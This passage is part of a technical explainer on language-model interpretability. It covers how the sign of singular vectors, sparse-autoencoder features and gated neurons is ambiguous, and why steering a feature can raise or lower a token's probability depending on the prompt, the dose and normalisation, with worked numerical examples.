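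Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, so every pair of singular vectors has this ambiguity. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, applied it to attention heads. A head's raw attention score between two positions is

Σ_i λ_i (q_i·h₁)(k_i·h₂)

where h₁ is the state at the position collecting information, h₂ is the state at the position supplying it, q_i and k_i are a pair of singular vectors, and λ_i is their singular value. Dot products of −3 and −2 raise the score exactly as much as dot products of 3 and 2.

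The researchers call these vectors "unoriented" and include both signs when they compare heads. They also had a language model describe the text that matches each vector, and several of the clearest descriptions belong to reversed vectors. In one early head of Llama 3.2 1B, −q₁ matches years and numbers, while −k₁ matches the fragments "pre" and "post". The vectors in a pair must change sign together. A head's output has its own pairs, in which v_i reads from the supplying position and o_i is the direction the head writes. In another head, the description "references to Christmas and related holiday concepts" belongs to −v₁, so the corresponding token list comes from projecting −o₁ rather than o₁.

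Ablation doesn't show which end is positive. Setting one singular value, λ_i, to zero weakened the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" as expected, but it removed both ends of the pair at once.

The sign of a principal component is ambiguous too. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the axis along which they vary most. The variance is the same in both directions along that axis, so the sign that software returns is a matter of convention.

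### Directions with labels

Labelled examples can determine a direction's sign. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) compares three standard ways to build a direction that separates human-written from AI-generated text in a language model's internal states. The first subtracts the average state on human texts from the average state on AI texts, so the result points from human to AI. The second trains a logistic-regression classifier and uses its weights, which point towards whichever class the researchers coded as 1. The third pairs AI texts with human texts, subtracts one state from the other in each pair, and takes the first principal component of the differences. The subtraction uses the labels, but the component's sign is still arbitrary, so a researcher has to check which side the AI texts fall on.

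The orientation did not matter for their detector. It measures how closely a text's state aligns with the direction at each layer, and a second classifier learns a coefficient for each measurement. If a direction were reversed, its coefficient would change sign and the detector would give the same answers. High detection accuracy is therefore not evidence that a direction points the right way.

Labels also fix the sign only relative to the contrast the researchers chose. A "formal minus casual" vector is as valid as a "casual minus formal" vector, and their token lists are in reverse order. If the contrast is a concept against a neutral baseline, only the positive end stands for a particular concept.

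### Features that are never negative

An ordinary SAE needs no labels to fix the sign, because its activations are never negative and an active feature always adds its output direction. Whenever the feature is active, it directly raises the logits of the tokens at the top of the list and lowers those of the tokens at the bottom.

A feature that cannot take negative values cannot represent both sides of a contrast. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) show in *AbsTopK* that the three common SAE activation functions, ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, each correspond to one step of a standard algorithm for rebuilding a vector from few components. Each function assumes a different penalty on active components, but all three forbid negative values. To represent a male–female axis, an SAE must therefore use two features with opposite directions or lose one side. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls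 the two-feature solution sign splitting and notes that it doubles the number of features used for each such axis.

Zhu and colleagues' alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the activations are (3, −4, 1, −0.5) and k is 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, whereas AbsTopK keeps −4 and 3. They show one feature that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in sentences that differ only in that word. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a different design that also lets one feature handle positive and negative evidence along a shared direction.

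AbsTopK's measured gains over JumpReLU and TopK are modest. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK features raised the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 79.1 for JumpReLU and 78.2 for TopK. It also lowered a general-knowledge score slightly less than the other two did. These results suggest that signed activations are useful, but they don't show how many features have two meaningful ends.

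When an SAE allows negative activations, the sign of a feature is also arbitrary, as it is for a singular vector. Negating the feature's encoder vector, encoder bias and decoder vector together flips the sign of its activation and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Neither of the feature's two token lists therefore has priority, and a dashboard should show the texts that activate the feature positively next to one list and the texts that activate it negatively next to the other.

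A direction and its reverse need not have opposite meanings. *Energy-Based Spherical Sparse Coding* (2017), a paper on image recognition, keeps positive and negative activations separate because a component and its negative "do not necessarily have opposite visual semantics". A classifier can then give the two signs unrelated meanings or treat them as equivalent.

### Neurons that fire both ways

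Many current models have signed activations built in. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation can dip only slightly below zero, so a strongly active neuron always adds its output vector, much as an SAE feature does. Llama, Gemma and OLMo use gated neurons instead. Each of these has two input vectors, w_gate and w_in, and adds

Swish(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x) · w_out

to the residual stream, where x is the normalised state. (Gemma uses a close relative of Swish.) The Swish function is close to the ReLU, with a shallow dip just below zero, but the second factor can take either sign. If w_gate·x is 5 and w_in·x is 3, the neuron adds about 15 times w_out. If w_in·x is −3, it subtracts about 15 times w_out.

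*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* explains that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the model unchanged, so neither end of the token list for w_out is naturally the top. Skewness alone therefore cannot distinguish a gated prediction neuron from a gated suppression neuron.

The paper's case studies, from the last layers of OLMo-7B, include neurons that are mainly useful when they fire negatively. One neuron in layer 30 promotes "when" by firing negatively. This happens when the state contains time-related content but "when" is not yet among the predictions. If the time-related content is missing too, the neuron fires positively and pushes "when" down further. A reader who looked only at the top of the list for w_out would miss "when".

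A neuron in layer 31 is harder to summarise. Its reversed output vector lies closest to forms of "again". Strong positive activations, which push against "again", often occur on punctuation where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". The paper suggests that the neuron stops the model from predicting the similar word "again" there. Weaker negative activations occur where "again" is plausible, for example after "once", and make it more likely. These activations are possible because Swish dips slightly below zero, so the gate can be slightly negative and give a negative product when w_in·x is positive. Other negative activations have no visible connection to "again".

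In practice, a gated neuron's activations on text can indicate which side to treat as positive. In a sample of 20 million tokens, many of these neurons had a much larger peak activation on one side than on the other, and the larger side was often easier to interpret. But the researchers chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, so this may hold less often for other neurons.

### A topic without a polarity

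Even when the sign of a direction is certain, the token list may not show which of two opposite meanings the feature has. Feature 2250 in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B is an SAE feature, so its positive list is the one that applies when it is active. Liu and Deng show "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust" among its top tokens. These tokens are clearly about trust, but they don't show whether the feature makes the model more trusting or more suspicious.

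The list passes their classifier because the tokens' average spelling similarity (0.47) and average cosine similarity (0.52) are both well above the cutoffs. Antonyms like these score high on spelling similarity because a prefix that reverses a word's meaning adds only a few letters. Their language-model judge would also miss the problem, because the tokens do share a topic.

Antonyms appear together because words that fit the same contexts have similar rows in W_U, and "trust" and "distrust" follow many of the same openings, such as "voters' growing" or "a deep". Their rows differ by a smaller component that reflects contexts favouring one word over the other. In Gemma 2, the cosine of 0.52 measures the similarity directly, because the token embeddings Liu and Deng used are also the rows of W_U.

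Suppose the unembedding rows for "trust" and "distrust" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.52. A feature whose output direction is exactly the "trust" row gives "trust" a weight of 1 and "distrust" a weight of 0.52, far more than an unrelated token would get. "Distrust" will therefore probably appear near the top of the feature's token list, even though the feature raises the odds of "trust" over "distrust". A feature pointing midway between the two rows gives both tokens the same weight and favours neither. The two features' top-token lists could contain the same words, and only the gap between the weights of "trust" and "distrust" would distinguish them.

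Some lists are one-sided. Another feature in the same layer has "positive", "favorable", "triumphant" and "prosperous" among its top tokens, with no negative terms. But this doesn't establish what the feature makes the model assert, because English often expresses polarity with a separate word such as "not", and a list of single tokens cannot represent "not favorable".

A mixed list may also be accurate. If a feature represents the topic of trust and other features determine whether the text is trusting, it should raise both words. Labeling it "trust" and expecting steering to make the model more trusting would be a mistake. Liu and Deng's ablations don't resolve this for features like 2250, because their reported results have no signs.

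One remedy is to project onto the difference between two rows instead of onto each row separately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does this with "Yes" and "No". The study examines how Gemma 3 27B can sometimes report that researchers have added a concept's steering vector to its residual stream. Its features come from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the output of a feed-forward block from its input. For each feature, the researchers computed

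activation × d·(row for "Yes" − row for "No")

A negative score means that the feature directly favours "No". The researchers reset the 200 features with the most negative scores to the activations they have without an added vector. The share of trials in which the model reported an added concept fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, as one would expect if these features push towards "No". Doing the same to the 200 features with the most positive scores made no measurable difference. The sign of the direct effect therefore predicted influence on the answer well for the negative group but poorly for the positive group.

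### Reading the negative list

An active SAE feature directly lowers the logits of the tokens at the bottom of its logit-lens list, just as it raises those at the top. But Bloom and Lin found that the bottom tokens are usually much harder to interpret.

The softmax may explain why the negative end of the list is hard to read. Lowering the logit of a token whose probability is already near zero hardly changes the model's output, so training puts little pressure on which improbable tokens a feature lowers. But a large enough increase can make even an improbable token likely. The bottom of the list may then be whatever tokens happen to lie furthest from d, which favours fragments and tokens with long unembedding rows. This explanation is an inference from how the softmax works, and Bloom and Lin do not test it. If it is right, negative lists should be readable mainly when a feature separates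 likely tokens with similar probabilities.

GPT-2 feature 2896, which raises men's names and titles, fits that prediction. Bloom and Lin describe its ten lowest tokens as "very female-oriented". The feature often fires at the punctuation after "he" or "his", where the next person mentioned could be male or female, and lowering the female terms helps the model predict which.

Bloom and Lin call it only a "plausible exception". The feature's weights lack the negative skewness that would mark it as a suppression feature, so their statistical screening would not have found it. They noticed the female terms only while inspecting the feature for another reason. The evidence is also limited to the feature's direct effect, and the model's tied embeddings can put input tokens on the output list. Ablating the feature and recording the signed change in "she" and "her" would show whether it suppresses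 them.

The negative list of a male feature may not match the positive list of a female feature, because both features may share a component for "person" or "pronoun". The lists would match if the SAE had split one axis into two exactly opposite directions. Computing the cosine between the two decoder vectors would test this, since exact opposites have a cosine of −1.

### Axes with two readable ends

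Directions with two readable ends were much easier to find in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The researchers built steering vectors for 500 concepts, each calculated as the state after a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" minus the average state for 100 unrelated nouns. They compared the 242 concepts that the model detected most often with the other 258. The average difference between the groups had "facts" and "knowledge" at the positive end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the negative end.

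They removed this direction from the vectors of the 242 well-detected concepts and extracted three principal components from what was left. They labeled the components using the token lists, the most extreme concepts on each axis, and the text the model wrote when steered each way.

| Component | Evidence for the positive end | Evidence for the negative end |
|---|---|---|
| Second: abstract (+) to concrete (−) | Tokens "Concepts", "Definitions", "Theory"; concepts Frustration, Probability, Causality; steering gives philosophical text | Concepts Eagles, Falcons, Beetles; steering gives sensory text about "adorable creatures" |
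| Third: careers (+) to emotions (−) | Tokens "profession", "vocational", "Colleges"; concepts Journalists, Surgeons, Electricians | Tokens "Emotion", "torment" and the German "Gefühl" and "Liebe"; concepts Regret, Guilt, Nostalgia |

The first component runs between casual and formal. Its sign is arbitrary, as for any principal component, but the labels don't depend on the sign because each end has its own evidence. If the researchers had computed −v instead of v, the tokens, concepts and steering results would all have switched ends together. The concepts and steering results matter most for the second component, where the study uses animal concepts and steering rather than tokens to support the "concrete" end.

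These axes probably have two readable ends because the data lie on both sides of them. A principal component of concept vectors has some concepts at each end, whereas an SAE feature is active on one side only, and its training doesn't require the other side to mean anything. The two ends of a component still need not be opposites. For example, one component has emotions at one end and careers at the other, presumably because the researchers' list of concepts included many of both.

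The researchers checked the polarity of the average difference between the two groups by steering Gemma with it on ordinary prompts. Positive doses made the model's answers more assertive and less cautious, which agrees with "facts" at one end and "confused" at the other. The effect on detecting added concepts, the task under study, was less simple. The researchers also steered with A − B and B − A for pairs of concepts A and B. If detection depended on one direction, at most one of the two vectors could trigger it. Both did so in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of poorly detected ones. Reversing the vectors in those cases also reversed their token lists, but the model still reported an added concept.

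## Why can a promoted token become less likely?

Once a researcher knows a feature's sign, its logit weights show which logits it raises and which it lowers, but not which tokens become more likely. Probabilities sum to 1, so a token whose logit rises by 1 can become less likely if the logits of its strongest competitors rise by 3. This can happen even with a feature in the last layer, whose contribution no later layer can alter.

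### The average that a token has to beat

Write z_t for the logit of token t on some prompt. Steering with dose α changes it to z_t + α·w_t, so the probability of t becomes

p_t = e^(z_t + α·w_t) / Σ_s e^(z_s + α·w_s)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives

log p_t = z_t + α·w_t − log Σ_s e^(z_s + α·w_s)

As the dose increases, the middle term changes at the rate w_t. The last term changes at a rate equal to the sum of every token's logit weight times its current probability. Together they give

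d log p_t / dα = w_t − Σ_s p_s·w_s

The sum on the right is the average logit weight, counting each token in proportion to its current probability. A token becomes more likely only if its weight is above this average. The weights are the same on every prompt, but the average varies because the probabilities do.

With a vocabulary of three tokens, a feature might have logit weights of 0 for "the", +1 for "safe" and +3 for "danger". The table shows two prompts on which the model starts from different probabilities. A token's growth rate is its weight minus the average weight under those probabilities, which is 0.20 on prompt A and 1.70 on prompt B.

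| Token | Logit weight | Probability on A | Growth rate on A | Probability on B | Growth rate on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −1.70 |
| safe | +1 | 0.05 | +0.80 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| danger | +3 | 0.05 | +2.80 | 0.50 | +1.30 |

A small positive dose of the feature changes the logits identically on prompts A and B, but it makes "safe" more likely on A and less likely on B. On prompt B, "danger" already has half the probability, and part of its large gain comes from "safe".

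Even a token near the top of a real list can become less likely. The top two tokens for the GPT-2 feature for dashes and closing brackets, described earlier, are ")—" with a weight of 1.97 and "—" with a weight of 1.69. If a prompt already made ")—" 90% likely and the other tokens had an average weight of 0, the overall average would be 1.77, so strengthening the feature would make "—" less likely. Under this formula, only the token with the highest weight always becomes more likely with a positive dose, and only the one with the lowest weight always becomes less likely.

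Ablating a feature is steering with a negative dose, so it can mislead in the same way. Suppose the feature in the three-token example is active at 0.4 on prompt B. Ablating it raises the probability of "safe" from 20% to about 23%. A researcher who looked only at that probability would conclude that the feature suppresses "safe", even though its logit weight on "safe" is +1.

### Why zero has no meaning of its own

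Adding the same constant to every logit weight also adds it to the average, so no growth rate changes. Subtracting 2 from the weights in the example turns 0, +1 and +3 into −2, −1 and +1. The weight of "safe" becomes negative, but every probability at every dose stays the same. You therefore can't tell from the sign of a single logit weight whether a feature makes a token more likely.

TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, sets the zero point by subtracting the average row from W_U so that the logits average zero across the vocabulary, as its *further comments* explain. This convention is sensible because it removes any shift that a feature applies to all tokens alike. But it counts every token equally, whereas the average that determines whether a token becomes more likely depends mostly on the few tokens that are likely on the prompt.

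Comparing two named tokens avoids this problem. In the three-token example, the weight of "safe" is 1 higher than that of "the" and 2 lower than that of "danger", and adding the same constant to every weight doesn't change those gaps. A positive dose therefore raises the odds of "safe" relative to "the", and of "danger" relative to "safe", on every prompt. So whether a feature promotes "safe" has a fixed answer only when "safe" is compared with a particular token.

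*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap activations between runs of a model, recommends such logit differences over probabilities and single logits. It notes that adding 2 to a logit may raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. If the other logits don't change, the probability rises from 0.16% to 1.2%, for example, or from 50% to 88%. With single logits, a component that raises every logit appears to promote the token under study. The logit changes that Liu and Deng recorded in their ablations may include shifts of this kind. A logit difference can grow only because the alternative token's logit fell, so the guide advises checking each token separately too.

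### Rising, then falling

The growth rates above apply to a small dose. A larger dose changes the probabilities and therefore the average. The next table shows prompt A at increasing doses.

| Dose α | the | safe | danger | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.746 | 0.068 | 0.186 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.441 | 0.067 | 0.492 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.941 | 2.84 |

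As the dose increases, "safe" at first gains probability and "the" loses it. The probability of "safe" peaks at about 7.2% near a dose of 0.73, where the average reaches 1, the weight of "safe". At higher doses "danger" gains probability while both other tokens lose it, and from a dose of about 1.33 "safe" is less likely than it was without steering. Two researchers who tested this feature on the same prompt, one at a dose of 0.5 and the other at 2, would report opposite effects on "safe".

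The average logit weight under the current probabilities never falls as the dose increases, because its rate of change is the variance of the weights under those probabilities. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if all the weights are equal. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026), a control-theory paper on learning algorithms, gives the same property in matrix form.

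In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) base a theorem about a much simplified model on this rising average. The model's vocabulary is divided into non-overlapping groups, each standing for one concept, and every context contains tokens from a single group. A token z follows contexts from its own group with probability a_z and all other contexts with a lower probability b_z. The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by an output matrix, with no attention, later layers or normalisation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that training reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly.

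Their steering vector is the average vector for contexts of the target concept minus the average for an equal number of other contexts. In this model the logit weight of a token, apart from a shift common to all tokens, is

M(z) = (mean log-probability of z after the target contexts) − (mean log-probability of z after the other contexts)

Tokens of the target concept always have a positive M, and all others have an M of zero or below. Theorem 3.3 in the paper shows that as the dose increases, the probabilities of the tokens with the highest M always rise and those of the tokens with the lowest M always fall. The probability of every other token rises to a single peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower dose than tokens inside it.

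As the dose goes from very negative to very positive, the average M rises steadily from the lowest M to the highest, passing each value in between exactly once. A token's probability peaks when the average passes that token's M. A token outside the concept has a lower M, so its probability peaks at a lower dose.

An example in the paper uses a vocabulary of lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Suppose that after any context the model gives 90% of the probability to letters of the same kind and 5% to each of the other two kinds, spread evenly within each kind. A vector that steers from uppercase to lowercase is then applied after an uppercase context. Greek letters have an M of zero because they are equally likely after uppercase and lowercase contexts. Their total probability still rises from 5% to 10.5% at a dose of 0.5, then returns to 5% at a dose of 1 and falls to 0.3% at a dose of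 2. It rises at first because the average M is strongly negative while uppercase letters dominate. Someone who measured only at a dose of 0.5 might conclude that the vector promotes Greek letters.

The theorem's single peak follows from the softmax alone whenever the logits change in proportion to the dose, but the ordering of the peaks also requires every token of the target concept to have a higher M than every other token. Real concepts don't divide a vocabulary this cleanly, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that their contexts are unrealistic.

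A token can also become less likely while its concept grows stronger. In the same model, the average probability of the target concept's tokens rises at every dose, along an S-shaped curve. One token in the group can fall because another is rising faster. For example, if "safe" and "danger" both belong to a concept such as "risk", "safe" can fall as "danger" rises.

### Tests on real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then steered eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They used twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B generated 500 passages expressing it. The steering vector was the average internal state on these passages minus the average on 500 others, which either expressed the opposite or were generated by the model being steered, from an empty prompt.

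They added each vector at every position of a prompt and tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at a dose of 200. In the middle and late layers, most of these probabilities rose, peaked and fell, while a few kept rising, as the theorem predicts. In early layers the pattern only partly held, and the tokens that came to dominate were less often related to the concept.

These plots show the peak clearly but provide little evidence about whether unrelated tokens peak sooner, because they track tokens that were still among the eight likeliest at a dose of 200. Such tokens have high logit weights, and most of those tracked were related to the concept. When the researchers steered the final layer, the tokens that dominated were those with the highest M. This was not generally true when they steered a middle layer, as expected if later layers change the vector's effect.

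A judging error in another test fits the ordering we would expect from the theorem. A judge model checked texts from a small Gemma model steered towards "evil", and its results showed the concept appearing early, dipping, then returning. The early texts contained words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. These loosely related words had become common before the words central to the concept. Stricter instructions for the judge removed most of the false early rise.

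Scores for whole texts can rise and then fall for a different reason. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested personality traits at doses from 1 to 20 and found that trait expression usually peaked at a low or moderate dose and then declined, while coherence fell steadily. The S-shaped curve for a whole concept seems to conflict with this, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their main judge to count any word linked to the concept, even in a senseless sentence. Scoring a trait in an incoherent answer is a harder test, so a lower score need not mean that the concept's tokens became less likely.

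### What normalisation changes

So far each logit has changed in proportion to the dose, but a real model's final normalisation breaks that proportion. Llama, Gemma and Qwen use root-mean-square normalisation, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, these constants can move from the state onto the rows of W_U without changing any logit. Write u_t for the adjusted row of token t, h for the final state, ‖h‖ for its length and n for its number of entries. The logit is then

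z_t = √n · (u_t·h) / ‖h‖

Steering adds α·v to h, which changes the length in the denominator as well as the numerator. At a dose of zero, the slope of the logit is

dz_t/dα = (√n / ‖h‖) · [w_t − (ĥ·v)(u_t·ĥ)]

where ĥ is h scaled to length one and w_t = u_t·v is the logit weight. The factor in front is the same for all tokens, so it affects the size of the changes and not their order. Inside the brackets, the subtracted term is the product of two quantities. The first, ĥ·v, measures how far v points along the current state, and therefore how quickly steering lengthens it. The second, u_t·ĥ, is the token's current logit divided by √n. If ĥ·v is positive, the correction is largest for the tokens that the model already favours.

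The toy direction from earlier sections, v = (1, 0.5), shows how much this can matter. The rows were (2, 0) for "tea", (1, 1) for "coffee" and (−1, 0) for "Ohio". Suppose the current state is (4.8, 1.4), which has length 5. Then ĥ is (0.96, 0.28) and ĥ·v is 1.10.

| Token | Logit weight w_t | Correction (ĥ·v)(u_t·ĥ) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 2.11 | −0.11 |
| coffee | 1.5 | 1.36 | 0.14 |
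| Ohio | −1 | −1.06 | 0.06 |

"Tea" is at the top of the readout, yet adding v lowers its logit and raises the other two. Normalisation discards the length of the state, so only its direction matters. The current state already points closer to the row for "tea" than v does, and adding v turns it away from that row. Without normalisation, a positive dose would always raise the logit of the top token in the list.

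A reversal like this is much less likely at the top of a real list, because the vectors have many more entries. In a model with 1,600 entries, a token with a logit of 20 has a u_t·ĥ of 0.5. A random v of length one typically has an ĥ·v of about 0.025 in size, so the correction is about 0.01. If v instead has a cosine of 0.5 with the state, the correction is 0.25, which could decide the outcome for a token with a small weight, but not for one with a weight of 1 or 2. A large correction is more likely when the feature is already strongly active, because its own contribution is then part of h and tends to make ĥ·v positive. The TransformerLens notes similarly recommend treating the scale as constant in most cases, except when the component under study makes up a good fraction of the state's length.

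Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, derive the same slope and draw two conclusions from it. Stretching or shrinking the state along its own direction changes no logit, because the logit weight and the correction cancel exactly. A vector perpendicular to the state has no correction at small doses, but at larger ones it lengthens the state and shrinks every logit that it doesn't support. A perpendicular vector half as long as the state reduces such logits to 89% of their original size, and one of equal length reduces them to 71%. A vector can therefore lower a favoured token's logit without being directly connected to that token.

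Zhang and Lin looked for this shrinkage in cases where a false claim in the prompt made a model abandon an answer it had previously got right. The misleading prompt made the state about 2% longer on average in Llama 3.1 8B but did not lengthen it in Qwen3-4B or GLM-4-9B. The correct answer's logit fell in all three models. The change in the state had average cosines between −0.06 and −0.15 with the correct answer's row. Zhang and Lin conclude that the change was nearly perpendicular to that row and turned the state away from it without suppressing the answer directly. But unrelated directions in vectors of several thousand entries typically have cosines of about 0.02 or less in magnitude, so these values suggest some direct suppression as well.

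The entropy neurons described earlier can make a model's top token less likely by lengthening the state. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found them in GPT-2 small and Llama 2 7B, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested the explanation by retraining GPT-2 models to work without normalisation. In the original GPT-2 Medium, removing the three strongest entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the predictions by over 3% but changed the prediction loss by only 0.1%. In the version without normalisation, removing the same neurons barely changed the loss.

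### Very large doses

Normalisation also sets a limit on steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits of a full transformer as

norm(h + α·v + R(α)) · W_Uᵀ

where h is the unsteered state at the steered layer and R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its own input before using it, so R(α) stays within fixed bounds however large the dose becomes. The term α·v keeps growing and eventually swamps the other two. Their Proposition 4.1 states the result: as α goes to plus or minus infinity, the logits approach

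norm(±v) · W_Uᵀ

In the limit of a very large dose, the formula no longer depends on the prompt. It reduces to the token readout of v for positive doses and of −v for negative ones. Liu and Deng compute their lists with the same expression, since they pass the decoder vector alone through the final normalisation. They point out that a running model normalises the vector together with the rest of the state, and the two calculations agree only in this limit. A result at a very large dose therefore can't test the list, because it reproduces the same calculation.

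In the toy example, the model starts with probabilities of 71% for "tea", 27% for "coffee" and 1% for "Ohio". If later layers add nothing, these approach 64%, 34% and 1% as the positive dose grows without limit. "Tea" is at the top of the direction's token list and remains the most likely token, but it ends up less likely than it was before steering. With a large negative dose, "Ohio" reaches 94%.

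Normalisation keeps the logits finite, so several tokens can share the probability, which would otherwise all go to the token or tokens with the highest weight. At a dose of 200, the ten most likely tokens under the vector for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The ten for lying included "truth" as well as "absurd" and "thieves", so the list again shows the topic but not which side of it the vector represents. At a dose of −200 in a middle layer, none of the tokens the researchers tracked was related to the steered concept. As the dose moved away from zero in either direction, the prediction loss on ordinary text rose and then levelled off, as expected once the output no longer depends on the prompt.

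### Twice the activation, the square of the effect

Between the small doses, where the slopes apply, and the very large ones, the relative probability of two tokens follows a simple rule as long as the scale of the state stays roughly constant. The shared sum in the softmax cancels when one probability is divided by another, which leaves

p_A / p_B = (the same ratio at dose zero) · e^(α·(w_A − w_B))

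The logarithm of the odds between two tokens changes linearly with the dose of a feature, so the odds change exponentially. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the same relationship for the odds between two concepts. A feature's natural activation acts like a dose. If a feature doubles the odds of one token against another at an activation of 1, it multiplies them by 32 at an activation of 5 and, since doubling the activation squares the multiplier, by 1,024 at an activation of 10.

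The examples on a feature's dashboard usually come from its strongest activations. A feature that greatly changes the prediction in those examples may barely change it at a fifth of that strength, even though its contribution to the logits is still a fifth as large. This may be one reason weak activations are often harder to interpret. The rule describes only the direct effect, so it is most reliable in the last layers.

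Normalisation eventually stops the growth. In the toy example, the weights for "tea" and "coffee" differ by 0.5, so under the rule a dose of 10 would multiply the odds of "tea" against "coffee" by about 148. But the actual odds start at 2.6 and fall towards 1.9.

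## Why is the sign hard to read on a neutral prompt?

Researchers can test which way a feature pushes by steering with it on an unrelated prompt, called a neutral prompt, and seeing what the model writes. A prompt can be neutral because the feature is inactive on it or because the concept and its opposite are both possible continuations. For example, a feature about trust is inactive on "The recipe needs two", but neither "trust" nor "distrust" could sensibly come next. Either word could follow "Asked about the new mayor, most voters expressed", but the feature may already be active there. Reading the sign requires both continuations to be possible, and most neutral prompts in use only ensure that the feature is inactive.

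### The prompts in use

Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged token changes over random passages. To test their feature descriptions, they also had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate a feature and five "neutral" ones that should not. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses neutral text to select features, keeping the 300 whose frequency of activation on task text most exceeds their frequency on neutral text.

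Others use an empty prompt, which contains only the start-of-text marker, so the model's predictions reflect how documents tend to begin. Steering tests most often use an open-ended phrase. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) uses "I think" throughout, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* uses "I believe that", "The first thing I heard was" and "If you think about it,".

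Neutral prompts are convenient because a researcher can use one phrase for thousands of features instead of searching for text that activates each one. For features with no known activating text, they are the only option. They also make it easier to tell where a topic came from. If the model starts describing wedding venues after "I think", the steering is almost certainly responsible. These advantages help a researcher identify a feature's topic, but they help much less with its sign.

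### The feature is off

A feature is inactive on a neutral prompt, so ablating it changes nothing, and the researcher has to add or subtract its output direction d instead.

Adding d imitates an active feature, but subtracting d doesn't match any activation the feature can have, because a ReLU-type SAE never assigns a negative activation. If the SAE re-encoded the state after the subtraction, it would normally still give the feature an activation of zero, and other features or the reconstruction error would have to account for the subtracted vector.

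The steered state may still be natural. Before the ReLU, the encoder computes a score that varies over ordinary text, and the ReLU turns every score below the threshold into an activation of zero. A small negative dose can leave the score within its usual range, so that range would be a sensible limit on negative doses.

It is unclear what a negative dose should do. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses steering doses of +10 and −10, with the negative dose expected to "de-emphasise, remove, or even invert" the concept. These outcomes look different if the concept is already in the text. On a neutral prompt the concept is absent, so weakening or removing it would look like no change, and only an inversion would be visible.

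There is little reason to expect that reversing a feature's sign will reverse its meaning. In one exploratory comparison of Gemma Scope SAE features, features with opposite meanings did not point in opposite directions, so subtracting "happy" need not add "sad". *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) found a related asymmetry when building steering vectors from SAE features. The features to steer towards formed a coherent group, such as encouragement and good wishes, while the features to steer away from ranged from references to crime to expressions of humour. Performance dropped when the researchers combined many features to steer away from with only a few to steer towards. They suggest that steering by avoidance may be inherently less effective. This makes sense because a text can fail to be encouraging in many ways.

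Subtracting a feature can work well when the behavior it promotes is already present. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracted a feature for checking an answer from several perspectives while an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model solved competition mathematics problems. Checks fell from 13 to 9 per response. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30, so the test gives little evidence about whether the subtraction hurts accuracy. The test also covered one feature in one model. On a prompt that elicited no checking, the same subtraction would have had nothing to reduce.

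### Unlikely tokens have little room to fall

A token with a probability of 5% can lose at most 5 percentage points, but it can gain up to 95. In the earlier three-token example, prompt A gave "the" a probability of 0.90 and "safe" and "danger" 0.05 each. A dose of +1 cuts "the" to 0.44, but a dose of −1 raises it only to 0.98. On prompt B, where "danger" starts at 0.50, the same dose of −1 cuts "danger" to 0.06. This dose lowers the logit of "danger" by the same amount on both prompts, but the effect on its probability is obvious only on prompt B.

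Most neutral prompts resemble prompt A because researchers choose prompts where the concept is unlikely to come up. Steering after "I think" often brings out the concept at a positive dose and seems to do nothing at a negative one. The prompt alone could produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that only the positive end of the direction has a meaning.

Sampling text makes the problem worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's probability can change while its tokens remain too rare to appear in samples, so a score based on sampled text stays flat. They sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every dose. Without steering, 32 samples of the next token on prompt A would contain "danger" once or twice on average, and not at all 19% of the time. At a dose of −1, they would almost always contain none. A researcher could therefore easily miss a drop of almost 95% in the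 probability of "danger". In a real vocabulary, a concept's tokens may each have a probability of one in 10,000 or less, and then even several hundred samples would rarely contain one, with or without a negative dose.

### The prompt affects which tokens gain

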